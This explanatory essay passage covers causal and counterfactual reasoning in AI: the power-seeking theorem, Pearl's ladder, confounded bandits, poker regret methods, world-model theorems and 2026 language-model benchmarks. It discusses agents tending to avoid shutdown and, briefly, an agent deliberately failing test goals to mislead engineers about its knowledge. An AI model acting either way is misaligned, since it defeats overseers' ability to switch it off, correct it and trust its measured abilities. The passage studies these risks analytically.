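To define "most", they take any reward function, shuffle which states receive which rewards, and compare how many of the shuffled versions favour each action. For example, suppose an agent can enter a shutdown state, state A or state B, and stays forever in whichever one it enters. There are six ways to assign rewards of 1, 2 and 3 to these states. Shutdown receives the highest reward in two of them, and in the other four the best policy is to avoid shutdown. If there were nine alternatives to shutdown and ten different rewards, shutdown would be best in only one-tenth of the possible assignments.

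The theorem covers much more complicated environments. When one set of long-run outcomes contains a copy of another, at least half of the shuffled reward functions make it optimal to head for the larger set. This version applies to agents that maximise their average reward over unlimited time, so rewards along the way do not count. Such agents tend to avoid shutdown, since it usually leads to a single state they cannot leave. The paper illustrates this with the layout and ghosts of the video game Pac-Man, without its usual scoring. If going left means immediate death, going another way is better under most reward functions, because an agent that survives can reach thousands of other long-run outcomes. A related result holds for agents that give more weight to near-term rewards, but it requires stricter symmetries in the environment.

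The result isn't true by definition, because in some environments seeking power usually isn't optimal. Turner and colleagues construct one in which an action leads to more power than another (3/4 against 2/3 on their scale) but has only a 1/3 probability of being optimal when rewards are random.

The theorem is a weak basis for forecasts because it is about optimal policies, which training rarely produces in complicated environments. It also assumes that the agent sees the full state of its world, whereas most real tasks involve hidden information. The paper acknowledges both limits and says that its results do not prove that superintelligent AI will seek power. They also do not establish when an agent that seeks power in this sense would disempower anyone else. Turner himself has since warned against using the theorem to predict what trained systems will do.

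The counting also does not show how likely a real system is to resist shutdown. Four of the six orders favour staying on, but that does not mean a two-thirds chance of resistance, because designers do not choose reward functions at random. A designer who wants the system to stop can try to pick one of the other two orders. Turner and colleagues reply that it may be hard to specify a reward function without bad incentives. This is plausible, but the theorem does not show how hard it is.

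Whatever its value as a forecast, the theorem is relevant here because it does not require the agent to reason counterfactually. The transition function gives the probabilities of what happens next if the agent takes a given action in a given state, which is interventional information. Together with a reward function, this is enough to determine the optimal policy. An agent could therefore have an incentive to avoid shutdown, and act on it, without being able to say what would have happened if it had acted differently last week. The theorem assumes that someone or something has already worked out the transitions, and counterfactual reasoning might speed up that work in an unfamiliar environment.

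### Pearl's view of reinforcement learning

Pearl thinks learning from trial and error falls short even of the interventional level. In 2023 he told Mackenzie that reinforcement learning was "at level one and three-fourths". A machine can learn from many games of chess that one move leads to checkmate more often than another, he said, but it can infer nothing about a third move it has not tried. He said it also cannot combine what it knows about actions A and B to predict the result of doing both without a causal model.

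This is right about a learner that only stores averages. For example, a lamp that is off might have two switches, either of which turns it on when flipped alone. Flipping both also turns the lamp on under one kind of wiring, but under the wiring common on staircases, the second flip turns it off again. A learner that has only tried each switch separately cannot tell which wiring the lamp has, however many times it repeats the experiment.

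But both of the abilities that Pearl says are missing are interventional. How likely checkmate is if I play the third move, and whether the lamp will be on if I flip both switches, are questions about the result of an action. Pearl tends not to separate the inability to answer such questions from the inability to answer counterfactual ones. He told Ford in *Architects of Intelligence* that deep learning cannot do counterfactuals and that "you cannot think about actions that you've never seen before". A system might learn to think about new actions and still be unable to answer counterfactual questions.

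Game-playing programs suggest that reinforcement learning can overcome the second obstacle, at least in games. DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess, shogi and Go in 2017 by playing against itself. A typical chess position allows about 30 moves, so the next four moves can go roughly 30⁴, or 810,000, ways, and most games soon reach a position that has never occurred before. AlphaZero's neural network estimates the chance of winning from such positions, and its search simulates sequences of moves that it has never played. It beats the best human players, so it must judge many untried moves and new combinations well.

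Pearl could answer, as he did about AlphaGo, that the rules of the game already amount to a causal model, and that AlphaZero's programmers supplied them. That answer is harder to defend for MuZero, a later DeepMind program that was not given a simulator of the game for its search. MuZero learned its own model from experience, used it to predict the rewards and prospects that would follow from a sequence of moves, and played chess, shogi and Go about as well as AlphaZero. So reinforcement learning can produce a world model, and some theorems suggest that sufficiently capable agents must have one.

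Still, MuZero could practise on millions of games in a small, unchanging world, which is impossible with real epidemics. Even in games, judgements about unfamiliar positions can be badly wrong. In 2023 an amateur Go player, Kellin Pelrine, beat KataGo, a program much stronger than any human, in 14 out of 15 games. He used a strategy that another program had found by searching for KataGo's weaknesses, and KataGo did not detect that a large group of its stones was in danger. Pearl's doubts about untried actions are therefore reasonable for many real settings. But they concern how well a system predicts the effects of its actions, and poor predictions would limit any planner, whether or not it could reason about alternative pasts.

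### The casino

An agent that knows the exact average effect of each action can also sometimes do better by using more than these averages. *Bandits with Unobserved Confounders*, by Bareinboim, Forney and Pearl, gives an example that develops the idea of a doctor who succeeds by going against her instinct. An unobserved confounder is a hidden factor that affects both the choice and the outcome.

A casino has two models of slot machine. It has discovered that a gambler's choice between them depends on whether the gambler is drunk and whether the machines are blinking, each of which is true half the time, independently of the other. The gamblers do not know this about themselves. The casino fits the machines with sensors and sets the chance of winning as follows:

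| Situation | Gambler is inclined to play | Chance of winning on machine 1 | Chance of winning on machine 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sober, not blinking | Machine 1 | 0.10 | 0.50 |
| Sober, blinking | Machine 2 | 0.50 | 0.10 |
| Drunk, not blinking | Machine 2 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| Drunk, blinking | Machine 1 | 0.20 | 0.40 |

The law requires machines to pay out at least 30 percent of the time. When inspectors test this by sending gamblers to machines at random, each machine pays out exactly 30 percent of the time, since its average across the four situations is (0.10 + 0.50 + 0.40 + 0.20) / 4 = 0.30. Gamblers who follow their inclinations win only 15 percent of the time. If they always did the opposite, they would win 45 percent of the time, the average of 0.50, 0.50, 0.40 and 0.40.

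An ordinary bandit learner compares P(win | do(machine 1)) with P(win | do(machine 2)). Both are 0.30, so it does no better than tossing a coin. The paper's alternative is to choose the action a that maximises

E(Y<sub>X=a</sub> | X = x),

the expected winnings from playing machine a, given an inclination to play machine x. For a gambler inclined towards machine 1, this is 0.15 for machine 1 and 0.45 for machine 2.

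The paper tests three learners, each in 1,000 simulations of 1,000 plays. All three use versions of Thompson sampling, which chooses each machine about as often as its estimated chance of being the best. A learner's regret is the number of expected wins by which it falls short of always choosing the better machine for the hidden situation.

| Learner | Average regret over 1,000 plays |
|---|---|
| Ignores the inclination | 150.47 |
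| Treats the inclination as one more piece of information | 11.03 |
| Uses the causal method | 0.94 |

Taking account of a gambler's inclination helps a great deal, but the learner in the middle row gets about 93 percent of the improvement without any theory of counterfactuals. It keeps separate averages for gamblers inclined towards each machine. The causal method does better partly because it can use existing records of what happens when gamblers follow their inclinations, so it only has to learn what happens when they don't. In a second game with different odds, the three learners had regrets of 83.56, 13.39 and 4.71.

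Bareinboim and colleagues point out that not every variable is a legitimate piece of extra information in this sense, and that one has to know how the data arose to tell which ones are. That is a fair point in favour of causal understanding, since somebody has to realise that the gambler's inclination is worth recording. Once they do, an experiment can answer the counterfactual question directly, by stopping gamblers just before they play and randomly sending some to the other machine. Park and Lee stress that a counterfactual can have an exact mathematical definition even when no experiment can answer it, as with the patient in the two-coin example.

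The advantage also disappears in many situations. Skalnes (2022), in *Sequential Counterfactual Decision-Making Under Confounded Reward*, proves that under certain conditions the best policy that uses the agent's inclination is no better than the best policy that ignores it. Intuitively, an inclination is useful only if it contains information about something hidden that also affects the result. If a program picks its first choice with a random number generator, that choice contains no information about the slot machines. An agent that already observes everything relevant, like the one in the power-seeking theorem, also learns nothing from its inclinations.

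### Regret in poker

Some of the strongest game-playing programs reason about what would have happened if they had played differently. Rock, paper, scissors shows the basic idea, with 1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for a draw. If a program plays rock against paper, it scores −1, whereas paper would have scored 0 and scissors 1. The program records a regret of 1 for not playing paper and 2 for not playing scissors. In the next round it plays in proportion to these regrets, choosing paper with probability 1/3 and scissors with probability 2/3. It keeps adding up regrets as it plays.

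After each round, the program answers a counterfactual question in the narrow sense. It keeps the opponent's actual move fixed, changes its own move and recalculates the result. This is trivial because the opponent's move is visible and the rules are known.

Poker is harder, because players cannot see each other's cards and make several decisions in each hand. In 2007 researchers at the University of Alberta introduced counterfactual regret minimisation, which handles both difficulties. The program plays against itself and, at each decision point, compares what each possible action would earn with what its current strategy earns. It weights the comparison by how likely the cards and the opponent's play are to lead to that point, assuming that the player itself was trying to get there. The word "counterfactual" refers to this assumption. The program then shifts towards the actions that would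 have earned more. In a two-player game where one side's gain is the other's loss, the average of its strategies over many rounds approaches one that no opponent can exploit.

Forms of this method helped the program Libratus beat four leading professionals at two-player no-limit Texas hold'em in 2017, and helped Pluribus beat professionals at six-player tables in 2019. These results are strong evidence that comparing actions with their alternatives can be an effective way to learn.

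Despite its name, counterfactual regret minimization does not always compute counterfactuals in Pearl's sense. The original version averages over every possible deal of the cards and does not condition on how any particular hand turned out. It calculates the expected result of an action against a given strategy, which is an interventional quantity. Faster versions deal a sample of hands and work out what other actions would have earned with the same cards, which is closer to Pearl's three steps. They can avoid most of the difficulty of abduction because a program playing against itself knows both players' cards.

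There are other ways to learn such games. Fictitious play, an older method, repeatedly finds the best response to the opponent's average behaviour so far, and it also approaches an unexploitable strategy in two-player games of this kind. In 2022, DeepMind's DeepNash reached expert level at Stratego, another game of hidden information, without using counterfactual regret minimisation. The finished strategy need not involve counterfactual reasoning either. It can be a large table of probabilities that a player follows without reviewing past hands, though Libratus and Pluribus also ran further calculations during play. Counterfactual reasoning is useful in poker, but expert play in games of hidden information does not depend on it.

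### Goals that mention what would have happened

A planner does need counterfactual probabilities if its goal refers to them. In the two-coin example, a doctor who cares only about how many patients recover has no reason to prefer either option. But a doctor who thinks harming a patient is worse than failing to cure one would rather not treat anybody if model B is true, because the treatment harms as many patients as it cures. If model A is true, she has no reason to object to the treatment, so she can't decide from the recovery rates alone.

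Pearl and several collaborators have argued that doctors should take such considerations into account when choosing treatments for individuals. *Personalised Decision-Making without Counterfactuals* (2023) calls their approach "dangerously misguided" and defends traditional statistical decision theory, which judges a decision by the outcomes that actually occur. The dispute is largely about what doctors should care about. If Pearl and his collaborators are right, good medical decisions sometimes require counterfactual reasoning.

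A planner can pursue most of the goals that people worry about in a dangerous AI system with interventional predictions alone, because finishing a task, acquiring money and staying switched on either happen or don't. An instruction to harm nobody who would otherwise have been fine is much more demanding, because the planner has to know what would otherwise have happened to them.

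## Can an AI become widely capable without learning cause and effect?

An AI probably can't become widely capable without learning cause and effect, if "widely capable" means able to do well after many kinds of change, or at many long tasks. Two theorems from researchers at Google DeepMind show that, under certain conditions, an agent with either ability must have learned a good deal about causes and effects. But neither shows that the agent must be able to answer counterfactual questions, and some dangerous systems don't meet the theorems' conditions.

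In 1991, by contrast, the roboticist Rodney Brooks argued that the world is its own best model, so a machine could behave intelligently by sensing and reacting, without storing a representation of its surroundings. Designers have since built many successful systems without giving them a world model, but the theorems concern what such systems must learn in training anyway.

### Fever on two wards

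A hypothetical AI system decides which hospital patients should get an antibiotic. Half the patients have an infection. Of the infected patients, 95 percent have a fever, and so do 5 percent of the others. The system loses 10 points for failing to treat an infected patient and 1 point for treating an uninfected one.

The best rule on this ward is to treat only patients with a fever. Among 1,000 patients, this rule leaves 25 infections untreated and gives antibiotics to 25 patients who don't need them, for a total penalty of 275.

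On a second ward, nurses have given everyone a drug that brings the temperature down to normal but doesn't treat the infection. A system that relies on fever treats nobody, while one that models infection as the cause of fever and accounts for the drug's effect ignores the normal temperatures and treats everybody, because missing an infection does so much harm.

| Cost per 1,000 patients | First ward | Second ward |
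|---|---|---|
| System that relies on fever | 275 | 5,000 |
| System that tracks the infection | 275 | 500 |

Nobody could have told the two systems apart on the first ward. A programmer could fix the first system by adding a rule, "treat everyone on wards that use the drug". The system could follow this rule without any model of why it works. But a third ward might give the drug to half its patients, and a fourth might have an outbreak, and each would need another rule. A system that responded well to every such change would have a very large set of rules, and an observer could work out from them what causes what.

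### Coping with change

Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, prove a general version of this claim. They consider an agent that makes a decision and receives a score, which depends on the decision and on some variables in the environment. The theorem has three main assumptions:

- The decision does not change the environment variables that affect the score. This fits diagnosis and prediction, but not most robotics.
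- No single policy is best in every possible environment.
- The agent does well after any "local intervention" on the environment variables, and after any random mixture of them. A local intervention changes a variable without taking account of the others, such as setting every patient's temperature to normal or raising it by one degree.

The theorem allows the agent to know which change has happened. Suppose that after every change the agent's regret, the gap between its expected score and the best possible, is at most δ. Then, for almost all decision problems of this kind, the agent's policies determine an approximate causal model of everything that influences the score. The model consists of a graph showing which variables cause which, and the probability of each variable's values given its causes. If δ = 0, the model is exact. For small δ, the largest possible error in the probabilities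 grows in proportion to δ, and the graph may omit weak causal links.

"Almost all" excludes finely tuned cases. For example, a variable might affect the spread of scores but never their average, so no decision would depend on it.

The proof works by finding the point at which the agent switches from one decision to another. Suppose an observer of the hospital system knows the costs and wants to find p, the probability that a patient is infected after someone forces the patient's temperature to normal. She hides the temperature chart from the system. She tells it that, with probability q, someone has forced this patient's temperature to normal, and that otherwise someone has cleared any infection. The patient is then infected with probability qp, and treatment is the better choice when

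10qp > 1 − qp, which means q > 1/(11p).

The observer raises q from 0 and notes the value at which the system starts to treat. If that value is 2/11, then p = 1/2. Half the patients were infected to begin with, so this means that lowering the temperature cured nobody. If the fever had been causing the infection, p would be 0.05 and the system would never start to treat. The first ward's records fit both directions of causation equally well, so a system that had learned only from those records could not reliably tell when to treat. Richens and Everitt call this a causal discovery problem hidden inside the task of adapting.

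Richens and Everitt tested a recovery procedure based on their proof in 1,000 randomly generated environments, each with two hidden yes-or-no variables, and measured how its errors depended on the agent's regret. The simulation demonstrates the method, but it isn't evidence that trained systems are robust enough for the theorem to apply. They also prove the converse, that an agent with a good approximate causal model has enough information to keep its regret low after changes to its environment.

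### Reaching many goals

A second theorem covers agents that act on their surroundings over time. In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) consider an agent that can reach many different goals in one unchanging environment. The environment has a finite number of states, and P<sub>ss′</sub>(a) is the probability of moving from state s to state s′ after action a. The agent has at least two actions, sees the whole state, and can eventually get from any state to any other.

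A goal is a sequence of subgoals, or a choice between several sequences. "Clean the kitchen, then the living room, then return to the charger" has three subgoals, so its depth is 3. An agent has failure rate δ if, for every goal up to depth n, its chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance. The theorem says that anyone who can observe the agent's choices can calculate an estimate P̂ of every transition probability P, with an error of at most

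√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ).

For example, if P is 0.5 and the agent has a failure rate of 10 percent on goals of depth 101, the estimate is within 0.075 of the truth. An agent that succeeds only a tenth as often as an optimal agent still yields an estimate within about 0.02 if the goals have depth 10,001. When the failure rate δ is small and the depth n is large, the error scales roughly as δ/√n + 1/n.

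The guarantee is weak for rare events. If P is 0.001, the bound for the first of these agents is nearly five times P. An agent can therefore satisfy the theorem and still know almost nothing about accidents that happen once in a thousand tries.

The proof relies on making the agent choose between two goals according to which is more likely to succeed. Suppose a robot can push a stiff door, which opens with probability 0.7, and can go back and try again. An observer lets it either press button A and then open the door at most k times in 10 attempts, or press button B and then open it more than k times. When k is 6, the second goal has a 65 percent chance of success, so a perfect agent presses B. When k is 7, that chance falls to 38 percent, so it presses A. The observer can estimate the probability as 0.7 from the switch at 7 out of 10, even though the robot might not store that probability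 as a number.

No such result holds for agents that optimise only for the next step. Richens and colleagues prove that such an agent can be perfect at every one-step goal even though its choices give no useful bounds on the transition probabilities. To open a door at the first attempt, a robot has to pick the push that is most likely to work, but it doesn't need an estimate of how likely that is.

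They also ran an experiment in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions. The agents learned from records of random behaviour, and all of them failed completely at some goals, so the theorem gives no useful bound on the error. Yet the recovered model was accurate on average, and its error fell roughly in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the depth of the goals the agents had learned to handle. This suggests the result doesn't depend on perfect reliability, although the environment was tiny.

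### Neither theorem reaches counterfactuals

Both theorems are about interventional knowledge, but they differ in how much of it an agent must have. An agent that adapts to changes in its environment must know which environment variables cause which others. An agent that reaches many goals must know how the whole state responds to its actions, but it might not know the causal links within a state. For instance, if each state records both infection and fever, the agent can predict the next state without knowing which of the two causes the other.

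The two-coin example shows why counterfactual knowledge is harder to establish. An agent treating new patients could do as well as possible at every goal involving treatment and recovery while making the same choices under model A, where the treatment does nothing, as under model B, where it cures some patients and harms others. So nobody could tell from its behaviour whether it knew that the treatment had saved a particular patient.

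*What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) proves that this limit holds in general. Even perfect knowledge of the transition probabilities is usually not enough to determine what would have happened in the same case under a different action, which requires a structural causal model.

The gap between knowing the effects of actions and answering counterfactual questions disappears when outcomes don't depend on chance. In chess, the position and the move fully determine the next position, so a player who knows the effect of every move also knows what position a different move would have produced. Similarly, if the agent in the two-coin example also had to handle changes in the hidden condition U, it would have to learn how U and the treatment combine, which would distinguish model A from model B. Real epidemics and institutions have many background factors that nobody measures, so the gap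 is likely to remain in those cases.

As of 2026, no extension of the theorems appears to show that capable agents in general must reason about counterfactuals. Park and Lee study choices among counterfactual actions, which give different mechanisms different versions of an input in the same case. But they assume that the decision-maker already has some causal knowledge and the means to carry out such actions, and work out which ones are worth trying. They don't derive that knowledge from the agent's success.

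### Where the theorems do not apply

Real systems rarely see the whole state of their surroundings, and many choose partly at random. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the 2025 theorem to such systems. Nayebi also allows for both conditions, and replaces the limit on the agent's worst failures with a limit on its average regret across the test goals. The limit on average regret is more realistic but gives a weaker guarantee, because the error bound includes a term proportional to average regret that deeper goals do not reduce. When the agent sees only part of the state, its success shows that it must remember enough of its history to predict the results that the goals depend on, but is no longer enough to identify the underlying transition probabilities.

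The 2025 theorem also assumes that the agent can always return to any earlier state. Death, permanent shutdown and a permanent loss of human control would all violate this assumption. The theorem therefore does not prove that an agent must have an accurate model of a world with irreversible events, though it might well have one.

An even bigger limit is that the 2024 theorem assumes an agent that copes well with every possible change to every relevant variable, which no existing system does. Richens and Everitt expect that agents robust to fewer changes would still have to learn some causal relations, though not the complete model. The 2025 theorem requires competence at only a small set of simple goals for each transition, but the goals are odd, such as opening a door at most seven times in ten. A system could be bad at these and still be good at the tasks people give it. As Nayebi points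 out, no theorem of this kind can show that an agent must make distinctions that its goals never test.

The theorems may therefore not apply to a narrow system. Richens and Everitt mention AlphaFold, a DeepMind program that predicts the shapes of proteins accurately but hasn't improved scientists' understanding of how proteins fold. A program could similarly predict which molecules were most poisonous without modelling how they poison people, and it might still be very useful to a murderer, who would supply the goal and the plan.

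The phrase "contains a world model" is also easy to overinterpret. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) notes that researchers use "world model" for many different things, and that even a policy for choosing actions can count as containing one implicitly. Richens and colleagues prove that an observer could recover a world model from the agent's choices, but not that the agent uses it to plan or could state it in words.

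### Why the precondition may offer little protection

The theorems partly support the claim that an AI system needs causal understanding to outmanoeuvre people in the open world. Doing so would involve long sequences of steps and opponents who change their behaviour, and a system that could handle a wide range of these would be similar to the agents the theorems describe. The theorems do not support the stronger claim that the system needs counterfactual reasoning.

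Even if the weaker claim is true, it gives little reason to expect lasting safety. If a company trains a system until it can do many long tasks in varied conditions, the system will have acquired much of the relevant causal knowledge, whether or not anyone intended it. A lack of causal understanding would then protect people only from systems that were not widely competent, which would be less able to take control anyway. If a system keeps adapting well to new situations, the fact that its designers never gave it a causal model should not reassure anyone.

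The theorems don't guarantee that training will produce such a system. Richens and Everitt note that an agent cannot learn a causal model if its training data don't contain enough information to identify one, and that it will then adapt poorly. Richens and colleagues add that the real world is open-ended and hard to predict, so training a general agent is at least as hard as learning an accurate model of it. A sceptic such as Pearl could welcome both points. But under these theorems, the missing knowledge would show up as poor performance, which AI companies are trying to improve.

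The proofs may have some benefit for safety because they include procedures for extracting a model from an agent's behaviour. Engineers might use this model to check a plan before the agent carried it out. So far, the procedures have worked only in very small environments, and they rely on the agent trying to succeed at the test goals. An agent that failed some of those goals on purpose could mislead the engineers about what it knew.

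### Is causal reasoning a separate requirement?

Some critics of current AI think that causal reasoning is a separate ability that models will not acquire just by getting larger. *What General Intelligence Requires* (Bakshi, 2026) lists it among 23 requirements for general intelligence, along with curiosity, embodiment and the ability to pass on culture. Bakshi, who works at a law firm in New Delhi, defines general intelligence as the capacity to acquire and use skills in any domain, given enough time and information. The list includes a requirement only if a system without it would fall short of this definition in some significant class of domains and the requirement does not follow from another one.

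Bakshi concludes that progress on one requirement is not progress on the others, and that scaling alone cannot produce general intelligence. He argues that high benchmark scores do not refute this, because the available benchmarks test only some of the requirements.

Bakshi and the DeepMind researchers agree that general intelligence needs causal knowledge. They also agree, in effect, that a system can do well on a narrow set of tests without it. They disagree about whether developers would have to supply causal reasoning separately. By Bakshi's definition, a generally intelligent system could acquire skills in any domain, including coping with changed conditions and reaching long-term goals. If the theorems carry over to realistic settings, training that produced those skills would also produce the causal knowledge.

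Two distinct abilities can still develop together. Feeding a child increases both height and weight, though neither can be defined in terms of the other. To show that scaling will fail, Bakshi needs evidence that larger models stop improving at causal tasks while they continue to improve at others. He accepts that some items on the list may follow from others or be solved by designs already under development.

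Bakshi's list also treats intervention and counterfactual inference as a single requirement. The theorems give a reason to separate them, because wide competence can require a system to learn the effects of actions without requiring it to learn what would have happened in a particular case. Developers are therefore more likely to have to add counterfactual reasoning than an understanding of interventions. Even then, Bakshi's argument is only against relying on scaling alone, and developers can also let systems run experiments, train them in simulators or give them explicit causal models.

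## Can current AI systems answer counterfactual questions?

Current AI systems can answer many counterfactual questions. When a question states what causes what, the best models tested in 2026 get more than 90 percent right on one standard benchmark. How they do it is less clear, because shortcuts work on many of that benchmark's questions. The same models give weaker answers to open questions, such as how the world would differ if smartphones had never caught on.

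### What the causal hierarchy theorem rules out

The main theoretical reason to expect failure is Bareinboim and colleagues' causal hierarchy theorem. Roughly, data from one level of the ladder of causation are almost never enough to answer questions on a higher level without added assumptions.

The counterfactual level collapses to the interventional level at a structural causal model M if every model that agrees with M on all interventional questions also agrees with it on all counterfactual ones. Collapse to the associational level is defined in the same way. As *Neural Causal Abstractions* (2024) states the result, the models at which a collapse happens have measure zero among all structural causal models. A model picked at random therefore has zero probability of being one of them, just as a random point on a line segment has zero probability of being its exact midpoint.

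There is no collapse in the two-coin example, so models A and B predict the same results for every possible trial but give different answers about the woman who recovered. There are exceptions, such as chess, where nothing is left to chance. But according to *A Topological Perspective on Causal Inference* (2021), observations alone never settle all the interventional questions.

This theorem is why Fokoué puts language models on the lowest level of the ladder, "provably restricted to Level 1 inference." But the theorem is about associational data on the variables in question, such as a table showing which patients took a treatment and which recovered. A medical textbook, by contrast, reports trial results and explains how treatments work. No number of patient records could distinguish model A from model B, but one sentence could: "The treatment cures patients without the hidden condition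 and stops the others from recovering." A language model that had read this sentence could work out that the woman recovered because of the treatment.

Training text is observational data about what people write. The theorem implies that, without further assumptions, such text can't settle how people's writing would change under a new intervention. The theorem doesn't limit what a model can learn about medicine from sentences about medicine. Like a model, a student can't extract counterfactuals from a table of patient data alone, but she learns much of what she knows about causes from teachers and books.

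The theorem also doesn't apply to questions that supply the causal model, as most benchmark questions do, since the system then only has to calculate the answer. Fokoué adds that any apparent causal reasoning must come from regularities in the training data and not from real understanding. He may be right, but showing this requires evidence about how the AI systems work.

### Pearl's firing-squad test

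In 2023, Pearl told Mackenzie that he had reconsidered his proof that observational studies cannot answer causal questions, because he had not allowed for training text that contains causal information. He said the restrictions of the ladder "do not hold anymore because the data is text."

Pearl asked ChatGPT what would have happened to the dead prisoner if the first rifleman had held his fire. ChatGPT first raised side issues, such as the danger of shooting people. After more prompting, it answered that the second rifleman, assuming he had received the signal, could still have killed the prisoner. Finally, it gave the right answer for the right reason, which Pearl graded A+. It also supplied the technical term for an effect with more than one sufficient cause, overdetermination.

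One conversation is weak evidence, because Pearl's prompts may have steered ChatGPT towards the answer. The model may also have been repeating its training text, since *The Book of Why*, published in 2018, contains the puzzle and its solution. Pearl thought that ChatGPT had no causal model of its own and no structure in which to put new knowledge. "It won't generalize," he said, and he expected that anyone who asked it about inoculations, in a problem with the same causal structure, would have to prompt it again from scratch.

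Researchers can test that prediction by changing the story and keeping the structure. Pearl made a more modest claim on Making Sense in January 2026, that language models summarise world models written by people. A system could get all its causal knowledge from books and still apply it to new stories, as students do.

### Experiments in 2023

Emre Kıcıman of Microsoft Research and three colleagues reported in *Causal Reasoning and Large Language Models* that GPT-4 scored 92 percent on a multiple-choice test of everyday counterfactuals, about 20 points more than the best earlier system and 6 points less than people. In one question, a woman sees a fire, and the model has to choose what would have happened if she had touched it. Anyone who knows that fire burns can answer this without inferring any hidden background factors. Models also scored up to 97 percent at saying which of two quantities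 causes the other, such as altitude and temperature. However, the researchers found that the models could reproduce part of the dataset for this second test from memory.

*Causal Parrots*, by Matej Zečević and colleagues, named the suspicion that models only repeat causal statements. People often write that temperature falls with altitude, so a model can learn to produce that statement from word statistics alone. On this account, the model learns correlations between causal facts, which can look just like causal knowledge when the question is familiar.

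In *Reasoning or Reciting?*, Zhaofeng Wu and colleagues tested whether language models were reciting what they had memorized by changing a rule in each of 11 familiar tasks. One change was to do addition in base 9, where 27 + 62 is 100 instead of 89. GPT-4 was almost perfect at two-digit addition in base 10 and much worse in base 9. Wu and colleagues called the altered tasks counterfactual, but adding in base 9 doesn't require working out how a case with a known outcome would have gone if something had been different. The result does show that GPT-4's skills transferred badly to unusual conditions, which is a reason to distrust high scores on familiar tasks.

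Zhijing Jin and colleagues built a benchmark called CLadder to test formal causal reasoning. Each of its roughly 10,000 questions describes a small causal graph, usually gives some probabilities, and asks a yes-or-no question from one of the three levels. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) points out that the questions supply all the information needed, so the benchmark measures how well a model carries out an inference, not whether it knows what causes what in the world. GPT-4 scored 62 percent overall, compared with 50 percent for guessing. A prompt that led it through the steps of causal inference raised its overall score to 70 percent, but its score on counterfactual questions rose only from 61 to 62 percent.

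Andrew Lampinen and colleagues at DeepMind trained a system to imitate an expert who experimented on a small network of variables and then used the results to maximize one of them. The system never acted during training. When they let it act on networks with unfamiliar causal structures, it ran its own experiments and used the results. Passive training can therefore produce a strategy for discovering causes. But the training data included the expert's interventions, so they were richer than pure observations, and the system learned an interventional skill.

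### Scores in 2026

Clarke, Karn and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Causal Reasoning in LLMs*, used CLadder's software to generate 9,866 new questions. They tested a series of models up to GPT-5.6 Sol, as well as a random forest, a simple statistical classifier with no notion of cause and effect. The random forest used surface features of each question, such as its length, the first two probabilities in it, and whether it contained words like "increase." These are some of the results, as percentages of correct answers:

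| Question type | Random forest | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5.5, answering at once | GPT-5.5, reasoning first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All questions | 86.8 | 71.0 | 81.4 | 94.7 |
| Deterministic counterfactual | 48.6 | 67.1 | 70.1 | 94.0 |
| Indirect effect | 81.5 | 63.9 | 79.0 | 93.3 |
| Direct effect | 81.2 | 69.5 | 80.2 | 89.6 |

In deterministic counterfactual questions, as in the firing-squad question, the rules and the known facts determine the answer. The last two rows also cover counterfactual questions, which ask how much of an effect passes through an intermediate variable, such as blood pressure, and how much does not. GPT-5.6 Sol did about as well as GPT-5.5 when it reasoned first, scoring 93.5 percent overall and 93.4 percent on deterministic counterfactuals.

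Changing the stories in the questions made almost no difference to GPT-5.5's accuracy. It scored 94.1 percent on a version of CLadder that replaces ordinary nouns with nonsense words, and 95.2 percent on a version whose causal claims contradict common sense. A model that could only repeat familiar facts about the world would have done badly on both. But both versions have been public since 2023, so GPT-5.5 may have been trained on them.

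### Reasoning or shortcuts?

Clarke and colleagues think shortcuts are the most likely explanation for the high scores. CLadder's software produces questions with patterns that reveal the answers. Many questions about average effects begin with two probabilities, and comparing them is enough to get the answer. In one group of questions, the right answer depends only on whether the wording is "affect" or "not affect." The random forest learned enough of these patterns to beat GPT-5.5 when GPT-5.5 answered immediately.

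Language models can learn the patterns too. Clarke and colleagues trained four open models that had probably never seen CLadder and initially scored between 52 and 64 percent. All four scored above 80 percent after training on 2,000 examples and above 94 percent after 16,000. They can't prove that OpenAI's models also trained on such examples, because OpenAI keeps its training data secret, but many public websites hold copies of CLadder. Another research group noticed OpenAI's o4-mini producing CLadder-style text that nobody had asked for.

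Clarke and colleagues also removed information from the questions. When they deleted the background conditions and the description of the causal graph, five frontier models lost only 0.6 to 4.2 percentage points. When they deleted some or all of the probabilities, the models still scored 11 to 21 points above chance, even though the answers could no longer be calculated. In another test, removing "hard" from "hard-working" took GPT-5.2 from always answering a question correctly to almost never doing so. That question was associational, so this fragility is not limited to counterfactual questions.

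The deletion tests show that a high overall score doesn't prove causal reasoning, but they don't show that the models fail to reason when they have the full question. A model that calculates answers from full questions would still beat chance by guessing sensibly when information is deleted, especially since CLadder's stories often reveal the direction of an effect.

The results on deterministic counterfactuals are harder to attribute to pattern matching. The random forest did no better than chance on them, while GPT-5.5 got 94 percent. GPT-5.5 also gained 24 points by reasoning before it answered, which would be odd if it were just recognising a familiar pattern. A language model might have found a subtler pattern that the random forest missed, but nobody has identified one.

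### A second benchmark, with conflicting results

*CounterBench* (Chen, Singh and colleagues, 2025) tested counterfactual reasoning with 1,200 questions about chains of five to nine events with made-up names. A shortened example in the same style would be "Ziklo causes Blaf, Blaf and Trune together cause Vorn, and Vorn causes Kelp. We observed Trune. Would Kelp occur if not Ziklo?" The answer is no, because Kelp requires Blaf, which only Ziklo causes. Two doctoral students with expertise in causal inference answered 200 of the questions in four hours and averaged 97.75 percent.

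GPT-4o got 52.8 percent, barely better than guessing. It got 75.8 percent with CLadder's step-by-step prompt, and 89.4 percent with a more detailed prompt that guided it through Pearl's three steps and then told it to check its work. GPT-4o could evidently carry out most of the steps, but it did not combine them reliably without instructions.

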